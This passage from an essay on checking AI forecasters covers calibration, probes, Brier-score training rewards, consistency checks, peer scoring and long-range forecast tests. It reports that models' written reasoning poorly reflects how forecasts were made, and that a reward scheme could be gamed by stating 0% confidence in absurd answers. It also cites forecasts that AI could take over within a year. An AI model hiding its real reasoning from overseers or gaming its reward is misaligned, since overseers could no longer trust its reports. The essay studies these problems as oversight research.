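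Raw scores can be misleading about which topics a model is good at. In Nel's audit, Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the base rate on sports but worse on elections, even though its raw score was better on elections (lower is better). It scored 0.193 on sports, where always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.227. On elections it scored 0.172, but only 5 of the 24 questions resolved to "yes", and always forecasting that rate would have scored 0.165.

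Human crowds are also better calibrated on some topics than others. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. An overseer who uses a market as her standard should also check its record on the topic.

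### Better-calibrated information inside a model

Earlier work had found that probabilities derived from a model's internal states can be better calibrated than those it outputs. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small model trained for forecasting. The model answered each question in a few words and gave a probability that its answer would prove right. These probabilities averaged about 50%, but about 37% of the answers were right. When the model gave a probability of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time.

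Without changing the model, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's internal activity to predict whether the answer will turn out to be correct. The probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The error fell further on two general-purpose models, from 0.287 to 0.054 on one and from 0.255 to 0.102 on the other.

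For the forecasting model, the probe gave more accurate numbers than the stated confidence but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, both ranked the right one higher about 76% of the time. An ordinary rescaling of the stated confidence might therefore have done much the same as the probe. In a separate test on competition mathematics, with a model already trained for calibration, rescaled confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe ranked the answers better. The forecasting sample is also smaller than it looks, because its 3,020 forecasts are repeated answers to about 300 questions.

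A model's written reasoning was a poor guide to its forecasts. In 23% of the cases where removing a news article moved the forecast by more than five points, the reasoning showed no change. When the researchers made a larger version of the model answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the test questions, with nearly the same confidence, and was only about two percentage points less accurate. An overseer who reads the reasoning to decide whether to believe a forecast may therefore learn little about how the model produced it.

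### How training changes calibration

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the model's stated confidence does not affect the reward. A lucky guess stated with 99% confidence earns as much as the same guess stated with 20%. Sarfati and colleagues describe earlier findings that this kind of training can worsen calibration even while it improves accuracy.

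Damani and colleagues (2026), whose work they summarise, added a penalty based on the Brier score. If p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (p − y)².

For an answer with a probability c of being right, the expected reward works out at

c² − (p − c)².

The average score is highest when the stated confidence, p, equals the chance of being right, c. At that point it is c², so the model still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. An answer that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.36 on average if the model states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it claims certainty. Without the separate reward for correctness, the model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence in it.

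Ma and colleagues reported that the two aims can conflict during training, so their method trains the reasoning and the confidence statement separately.

Yes-or-no forecasting is simpler because the model can't choose an easier event to forecast, so a proper scoring rule can be the whole reward. Dai and colleagues tested a version of the open model Qwen3-32B whose developers had trained it this way on 5,120 questions drawn from news articles. On questions that resolved after its training, it had a calibration error of 0.046 and a Brier score of 0.137, compared with 0.111 and 0.158 for the original model.

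Single outcomes are a noisy training signal. The right probability that a die will show a six is one-sixth, but whenever a six comes up, a forecaster who said 100% scores better than one who said one-sixth. Levy studied this problem using school arithmetic questions with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, training rewarded a small model for coming close to the answer. In another, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance, drew a random "yes" or "no" with that chance, and rewarded the model based on the result. In one run of the noisy version, the model learned nearly as well as the one trained on the true answers. In a second run, with different random draws, it did little better than a model rewarded only for the format of its replies.

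Levy therefore used prices from the 512 busiest Polymarket questions as the training target instead of outcomes. After this training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to market prices than the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5. This is a belief-based check with the market as overseer, so where the market is biased, a model would learn the bias and score better for it.

### Whether calibration carries over to new kinds of question

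The most direct evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who collected 11,355 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. They used the older questions to fit several corrections to models' forecasts, then tested the corrections on questions that resolved from August 2025 to January 2026. They then tested the same corrections on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a source they had not used for fitting.

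Two of the corrections are standard. Platt scaling passes every forecast through one S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression uses a rising step function. Both adjust the forecast without using the question's content.

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Calibration error on Metaculus and Polymarket | Calibration error on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts as stated | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
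| After isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 |
| Trained on outcomes with a proper scoring rule | 0.046 | 0.159 |
| After Dai and colleagues' own correction | 0.046 | 0.059 |

The standard corrections helped on the platforms where the researchers had fitted them but made forecasts worse on the new platform, Kalshi. The version trained on outcomes did worst there, well behind the original model. An auditor who had seen only the results from the earlier platforms would have recommended the trained version over the original.

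A difference in base rates may explain much of this. Suppose a model gives 60% to many events on the old platforms and only 30% of them happen. The correction then changes 60% to 30%. If half of such events happen on the new platform, the original forecasts are 10 points too high and the corrected ones are 20 points too low. On the original test set, forecasters with weak discrimination had Brier scores around 0.14, which suggests most of those events turned out the same way, probably "no". On Kalshi, 42% of the questions in Nel's larger collection resolved to "yes".

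The untouched model had about the same amount of calibration error on both sets (first row of the table), but the errors differed in where they fell or in their direction. If the errors had matched in both respects, the standard corrections would have removed them on Kalshi too. An overseer needs to know where a model errs and in which direction to correct its forecasts, so a similar amount of error on both sets is not enough.

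Dai and colleagues' correction held up much better. It is a small language model that reads both the question and the main model's forecast, so it can treat different kinds of question differently. Its output is a mixture of Beta distributions over the event's probability. Beta(30,20) and Beta(3,2) both have an average of 60%, but the second expresses far more doubt about whether 60% is right. A single outcome can't distinguish them because both earn the same score, so the researchers also trained the correction on the spread of human forecasts. For Claude Sonnet 4, adding the human forecasts improved the Brier score only slightly, from 0.128 to 0.125, but forecasts that the correction marked as more doubtful tended to have larger errors.

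The corrected forecasts had a Brier score of 0.228 on Kalshi, compared with 0.133 on the original test set, even though calibration barely changed. Discrimination was only slightly weaker, so most of the increase probably reflects Kalshi's more evenly balanced outcomes. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one transfer between prediction markets, and the questions in both sets were filtered similarly by topic and trading volume.

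Other results are mixed. A version of the smaller Qwen3-8B, trained on about 52,000 generated questions with rewards for both accuracy and the Brier score, kept some of its advantage on Kalshi, with a calibration error of 0.093 against 0.116 for the original. It differs from the larger trained model in size, reward and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference. The calibration error of Sarfati and colleagues' probe rose from 0.044 on its usual questions to 0.064 on sports and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage. The probe still did better than the stated confidence on both, but an overseer who expected 0.044 everywhere would have greatly underestimated its error.

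Testing a model on more questions of one kind can't establish how well calibrated it will be on another. Suppose a model's average overconfidence varies between kinds of question with a standard deviation of 10 points. An auditor who has measured it perfectly on one kind should expect an error of about 14 points when applying that figure to another. Measuring six kinds reduces the error to about 11 points, and measuring a hundred leaves it at about 10. To reduce it further, the auditor has to find out what makes the kinds differ, such as their base rates or the reliability of the news coverage.

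Nobody has a good estimate of that spread for current models. Alexander says researchers still need to learn how forecasting success decays on less traditional questions. His first example is conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. If the spread is small, the manager can rely on a model with a good record on elections and prices when she asks about antibiotics, whatever prior it started from, but if it is large, she needs the model's record on resolved questions about antibiotic shortages.

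Auditors could measure the spread by holding back whole kinds of question. For example, they could fit every correction on elections, sports and prices, then score it only on drug shortages. This works for any kind of question with some resolved cases, but not for kinds with none, which are the subject of Christiano's argument about generalisation.

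## Checking claims that will not resolve for years

Some claims have no similar resolved cases to check against, and waiting for the claim itself to resolve provides very little information. Suppose the manager's hospital group has to decide this winter whether to help pay for a second antibiotic factory. The decision depends on how likely the only existing factory is to close permanently by the end of 2050, 24 years from now. The model gives this a 30% chance, and the manager gives it 3.5%.

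If a risk stays at r a year, the chance of the event within T years is 1 − (1 − r)ᵀ. The model's 30% therefore amounts to about 1.5% a year and her 3.5% to about 0.15% a year. Three years without a closure had a 95.6% chance if the model is right and a 99.6% chance if she is. The ratio is 0.96, so those three years lower the odds of the model's view against hers by only about 4%. An undecided colleague's confidence in the model's view would fall from 50% to 49%, and even 24 years without a closure would lower it only to 42%.

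A closure in any one year would multiply the odds by about ten in the model's favour, but by then it would be too late to build the second factory. Checking many similar claims would help more. If the two disagreed in the same way about 100 unrelated factories, three years without a closure at any of them would shift the odds by about 55 to 1 against the model. But few important long-horizon claims can be checked across hundreds of unrelated cases.

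The 4% figure also depends on the risk being the same every year. If the model forecasts that the danger will begin only in the 2030s, when the factory's equipment wears out, three quiet years are no evidence against that forecast.

### Consistency checks

A consistency check can find errors before the outcome is known, because some sets of answers can't all be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks for models whose answers people are not skilled enough to mark. The tester picks questions whose true answers must be related in a known way and checks whether the model's answers are too. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but doesn't identify which one.

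Researchers tried this check on chess programs that play better than any person. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. Yet doing so sometimes changed Leela Chess Zero's estimate of the winning chances by as much as 69%. Only 0.6% of 200,000 random positions produced a difference above 0.25 on the program's scale from −1 to 1, but a deliberate search for such positions found up to nine times as many.

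For forecasts, Fluri and colleagues checked four rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, rewording a question must not change the answer, a quantity such as the 100-metre world record must not rise over time, and conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule. GPT-4 strongly violated the first rule on 11% of questions and Bayes' rule on 59%. Part of that difference comes from the thresholds for a strong violation, since the probabilities had to miss 100% by more than 20 points under the first rule, but a mismatch of just over 4 points was enough under Bayes' rule.

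*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the list to ten rules and measured all violations in one unit, the profit that a bettor could guarantee. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance that the factory closes by 2050 and, in a fresh conversation, a 60% chance that it stays open. A bettor who could buy a ticket that pays $1 if it closes for 30 cents, and one that pays $1 if it stays open for 60 cents, would spend 90 cents and collect $1 either way.

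In their version, prices move as the bettor trades. If the model gives p to an event and q to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

Answers of 30% and 60% give a profit of 0.011, just above the 0.01 that counts as a failure. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to 90%, but they give a profit of 0.057. The measure is therefore stricter near the ends of the scale, which suits long-horizon claims because many of them concern small probabilities.

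A rule about conditional probabilities catches less obvious mistakes. Suppose the model gives a 20% chance of a trade war, a 50% chance of closure if there is one, and a 4% chance of both. The last figure should be 20% × 50% = 10%.

Scores on the conditional rule predicted accuracy surprisingly well. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built from eight language models on two sets of questions that had already resolved. The correlation between violations of the rule and Brier scores was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. Error rates on a test of college-level knowledge had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores.

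That is decent evidence that the conditional rule measures something useful, but it comes from a few older AI forecasters and from questions that resolved in the summer of 2024. Nobody has shown that the relationship holds over decades. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve by 2028, which will allow a test over a somewhat longer period.

A forecaster can be consistent and still be wrong. One who always says 50% passes the checks on opposites and rewording but fails the conditional rule, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. A forecaster who updates any prior by Bayes' rule passes all ten checks. The manager and the model could therefore both pass and remain at 3.5% and 30%.

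Making a model consistent doesn't solve this either. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the profit available from violations of one consistency rule. The forecasts became more consistent on that rule, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. A sensible correction of the model's 30% and 60% would put the chance of closure between 30% and 40%, which is no closer to the manager's figure.

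These checks require only that the manager and the model use the same rules of probability and give the questions the same meaning. The checks therefore work even when their priors are very different, but for the same reason they can't show which prior is better.

They can still reveal assumptions that she may want to question. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, point out that people tend to underestimate how fast risk adds up over time. A 10% risk in each five-year period adds up to 41% over 25 years. If a model gives 10% for the first five years and 12% for all 25, its answers are consistent with each other, but they imply that the danger almost vanishes after five years.

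### Scoring against other forecasters

Another substitute for the outcome is the judgement of other forecasters. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions. If people expect the other team to work hard and find the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

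But forecasters rewarded for agreeing can earn the same reward without doing any work. Suppose three people have to forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win only if they all give the same number. Zero would take no effort, 100 million a quick search, and 500 million serious modelling. If all three choose the same answer, none can gain by changing. Karger and colleagues rule out the low-effort answers by assuming that everyone knows at least one forecaster always works hard, and that everyone believes people who work hard will arrive at the same answer. They call this second belief a common prior.

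Their mathematical model shows why it matters. A forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π, so she reports

(α × her own estimate + π × her prediction of the others' average) ÷ (α + π).

A forecaster reports 7.5% if her own estimate is 30%, she expects the others to average 5%, and she cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth. The model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone starts from the same flat prior and receives information that is right on average, so she has no reason to expect the others to differ from her. If everyone's information were wrong by the same amount, all the forecasts would shift together, leaving the distances between them, and therefore the prizes, unchanged.

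A forecaster may also leave out a fact that only they know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This remedy works when the fact is in an article in an obscure language, but a model trained on millions of documents may have information that no one on a human panel could find.

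They also tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast quantities such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases for a date less than four weeks away. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. The median scores on a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Predicting the panel therefore produced forecasts about as good as predicting the outcome, although the accuracy group did slightly better on a second measure.

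The superforecasters scored −0.87, so their forecasts were close to the truth, and so was the target for anyone trying to match them. The experiment can't show what happens on questions where the panel is far off. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for long-range scenarios but acknowledge that the gains may be limited to a planning horizon of one to five years.

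Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that reward people according to how their answers relate to other people's. Karger and colleagues describe one in which respondents choose an answer and also predict how many others will choose each option. Honesty is the best strategy in this method only under certain assumptions, for example that everyone has the same prior about how many people hold each view. In another method, two people earn more the closer their answers are, which draws out what both know to be common knowledge but misses anything only one of them knows.

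Surrogate scoring uses a different approach, correcting for the judges' mistakes. Suppose a panel gives a yes-or-no verdict today on whether an event will happen, and its verdicts are wrong 20% of the time whichever answer is true. Let S(yes) and S(no) be the Brier scores that a forecast would earn if the event did or didn't happen. After a "yes" verdict, the surrogate score is

[0.8 × S(yes) − 0.2 × S(no)] ÷ 0.6,

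and after a "no" verdict, S(yes) and S(no) change places. For a 60% forecast, S(yes) is 0.16 and S(no) is 0.36, so the surrogate scores are 0.093 after a "yes" and 0.427 after a "no". If the event is in fact going to happen, the panel says "yes" 80% of the time, and the average is 0.8 × 0.093 + 0.2 × 0.427 = 0.16. The forecaster can expect the same score as if the tester had waited for the outcome.

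However, the tester has to know the 20% error rate. If the panel is wrong 80% of the time on this subject, the forecast scores 0.36 on average, the same as if the event were never going to happen. Some versions of the method estimate the error rate from how often judges agree, assuming they make mistakes independently. Judges who share a mistake agree more often, so these versions would rate them as more accurate.

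Forecasts of AI progress show that this can happen. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with results. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Problems around 2054, about 28 years too late.

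Someone who had expected 94% in August 2025 would have had to hide that belief to do well under reciprocal scoring. Karger and colleagues' main safeguard against biased judges is to choose people with strong track records. The superforecasters had such records, but had earned them largely on geopolitics. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect that AI would have little effect on employment or economic output by now.

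### Near events that bear on distant claims

The manager could instead look for an event that will resolve soon and bears on the distant claim. Suppose the factory's owner plans to replace its old equipment by the end of 2028. The manager and the model can each estimate how likely the owner is to cancel the plan, and how likely the factory is to close by 2050 if the owner cancels and if the owner doesn't.

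| | Chance the owner cancels | Chance of closure if the owner cancels | Chance of closure otherwise | Overall chance of closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Manager | 10% | 8% | 3% | 3.5% |

The overall figures are calculated from the others. The model's is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%. If the owner cancels, the odds shift by four to one in the model's favour, whereas waiting three years for the closure itself shifts them by 4%.

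But the cancellation tests only the first column. The model's estimate for 2050 would now be 60% and the manager's 8%, which is further apart than before. The model's success at predicting the cancellation would support its 60% only if people who predict an owner's plans well also know what happens to factories two decades later. No outcome before 2050 can confirm that this holds for this factory, so whether the manager believes it depends on her prior.

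The method works much better if the two agree about the link. Suppose both assign closure a 50% chance if the owner cancels and a 2% chance otherwise. The model's 30% then implies about a 58% chance that the owner cancels, and the manager's 3.5% implies about a 3% chance. By the end of 2028, their estimates of closure will both be 50% or both be 2%. Their disagreement about 2050 has therefore become one about 2028, which an outcome will settle. The manager and the model can have very different priors about everything else. They could still both be wrong about the link.

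Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as forecasts of what an action would cause. Karger and colleagues use the example of face masks. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths under a mandate even while believing that it saves lives. Similarly, the model may give a higher chance of closure if hospitals pay for a second factory, because hospitals would be more likely to pay if the first one were in trouble. Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if someone adopted the policy immediately and nothing else changed. People can never fully check the answer, because they see what happens with the policy or without it, but not both.

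AI forecasters have had trouble linking what they can measure now to the outcomes they forecast. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It had based this forecast on how long a coding task AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows what task length would correspond to this milestone, or whether any finite length would. People also disagree about how fast the trend will accelerate, so they make "vastly different predictions" from the same measurements. The group therefore added two other indicators, revenue and how much AI speeds up engineers' work.

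Forecasters can also use near-term results to revise the date of a distant claim. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. These dates assume that progress stays at 65% of the predicted pace. Leaving aside the effect of AI on research, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected progress to slow further as growth in computing power and staff slowed.

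### A human benchmark that moves

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

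They now think an AI system able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, the member who expected it soonest, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Later in November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

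No one yet knows whether these forecasts are right. Suppose a language model had assigned a 70% chance in August to such a researcher arriving before 2028. An overseer who checked that figure against the group's beliefs would have found it far too high. In November, the same figure would have looked reasonable. The model's score would have improved greatly even though the model had not changed and the forecast had not resolved.

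The manager's own check has the same weakness. If she raises her estimate from 3.5% to 20% after reading an industry report, the Brier penalty she expects for the model's 30% falls from 0.07 to 0.01.

A benchmark can move and still be good, since good forecasters should respond to strong evidence. The group's forecasts had already shortened in April, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. They shortened slightly again in August. If each revision was equally likely to go either way, three in the same direction would happen one time in four, so the pattern is weak evidence that the group updates badly. The November surprise is more informative. Lifland and colleagues treated it as evidence that their model had been wrong and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion.

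The new forecasts still depend on how people connect the indicators to the milestone. Extending the recent trend in one measure of AI's research ability gave a date of July or September 2027, and extending companies' own reports of how much AI helps their staff gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched METR's estimate for November, the median was February 2027, and the date was later when it also required a smaller speed-up in May.

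Asking many people may not give an overseer a steadier benchmark. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people reconsidering their dates in response to the same METR report, including Paul Christiano, who now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. If they all moved because of one estimate, their agreement is not much stronger evidence than the estimate itself. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain, so an overseer who picked a different panel in November could have reached a very different verdict on the same model.

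### Tests on the past

A tester can also use a claim that has already resolved. To check 24-year forecasts, the tester would give a forecaster only what people knew in 2002, ask about 2026, and score the answers today.

This works for language models only over short periods. A model whose training data end in January 2026 can be tested in December 2026 only on claims that resolve within eleven months. Levy's dated Wikipedia pages keep the model from reading later articles, but they can't remove what it learned in training. A developer could train a new model only on text written before 2003. That model would have seen much less data and might have a different implicit prior, so its record would be weak evidence about the model the manager uses.

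Choosing the past questions is difficult too. The tester knows which subjects turned out to matter, and may avoid questions that now look silly but seemed sensible at the time. Some new subjects have no useful past cases, and Paleka and colleagues give the example of pandemic questions before 2020. Since 1954 there have been only three separate periods of 24 years, and the events within each were shaped by the same wars and recessions. A tester who treats the results as a guide to 2050 has to assume the coming decades will resemble those three periods in relevant ways.

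People who wrote down forecasts decades ago at least had no access to the answers. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed such forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2019, in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, and concluded that we can learn very little from them. Many were too vague to score, or referred to facts that nobody can now find. Few gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to show how difficult they were.

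One example in the review is a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast was close, but it gave no range, so it provides no evidence about calibration. Extending the existing trend might have done as well.

Tetlock and colleagues provide better evidence. In 1988 and 1997, a small number of specialists and non-specialists estimated the probability that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasts also covered changes to countries' borders. The last of these forecasts could first be scored in 2022.

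| Average over the three periods | Brier score | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.046 | 0.078 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.023 | 0.076 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.033 | 0.128 |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.038 | 0.128 |

The calibration error was only 0.002 or 0.003 in every case. The specialists achieved about 59% of the possible discrimination on nuclear weapons and the others about 30%, but expertise made no significant difference on borders. Tetlock and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a rule that always predicted the base rate, though nobody could have known that rate in advance. Specialists beat the rule on nuclear weapons, and both groups beat it on borders.

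This shows that some long-range forecasting is possible, at least for things that change slowly. Errors on the Brier scale grew by about 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 for borders. The nuclear increase doesn't mean forecasters became worse at telling which countries would change, because the score for always forecasting the base rate rose twice as fast. Only 1 of the 42 nuclear questions came true within five years, but 5 did within 25, which raised that score from 0.023 to 0.105, or about 0.004 a year.

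The evidence is also thinner than the number of questions, 42, suggests. The five came from only three countries, since Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both years and India in one. A single event could also have changed the conclusion about who forecasts well. Tetlock and colleagues asked how the results would change if history had gone differently, and found that the specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

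The study is least informative about small probabilities. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten points, with instructions to round down to zero any estimate closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. The manager's 3.5% would also have been recorded as zero, just like a forecast of one in a million.
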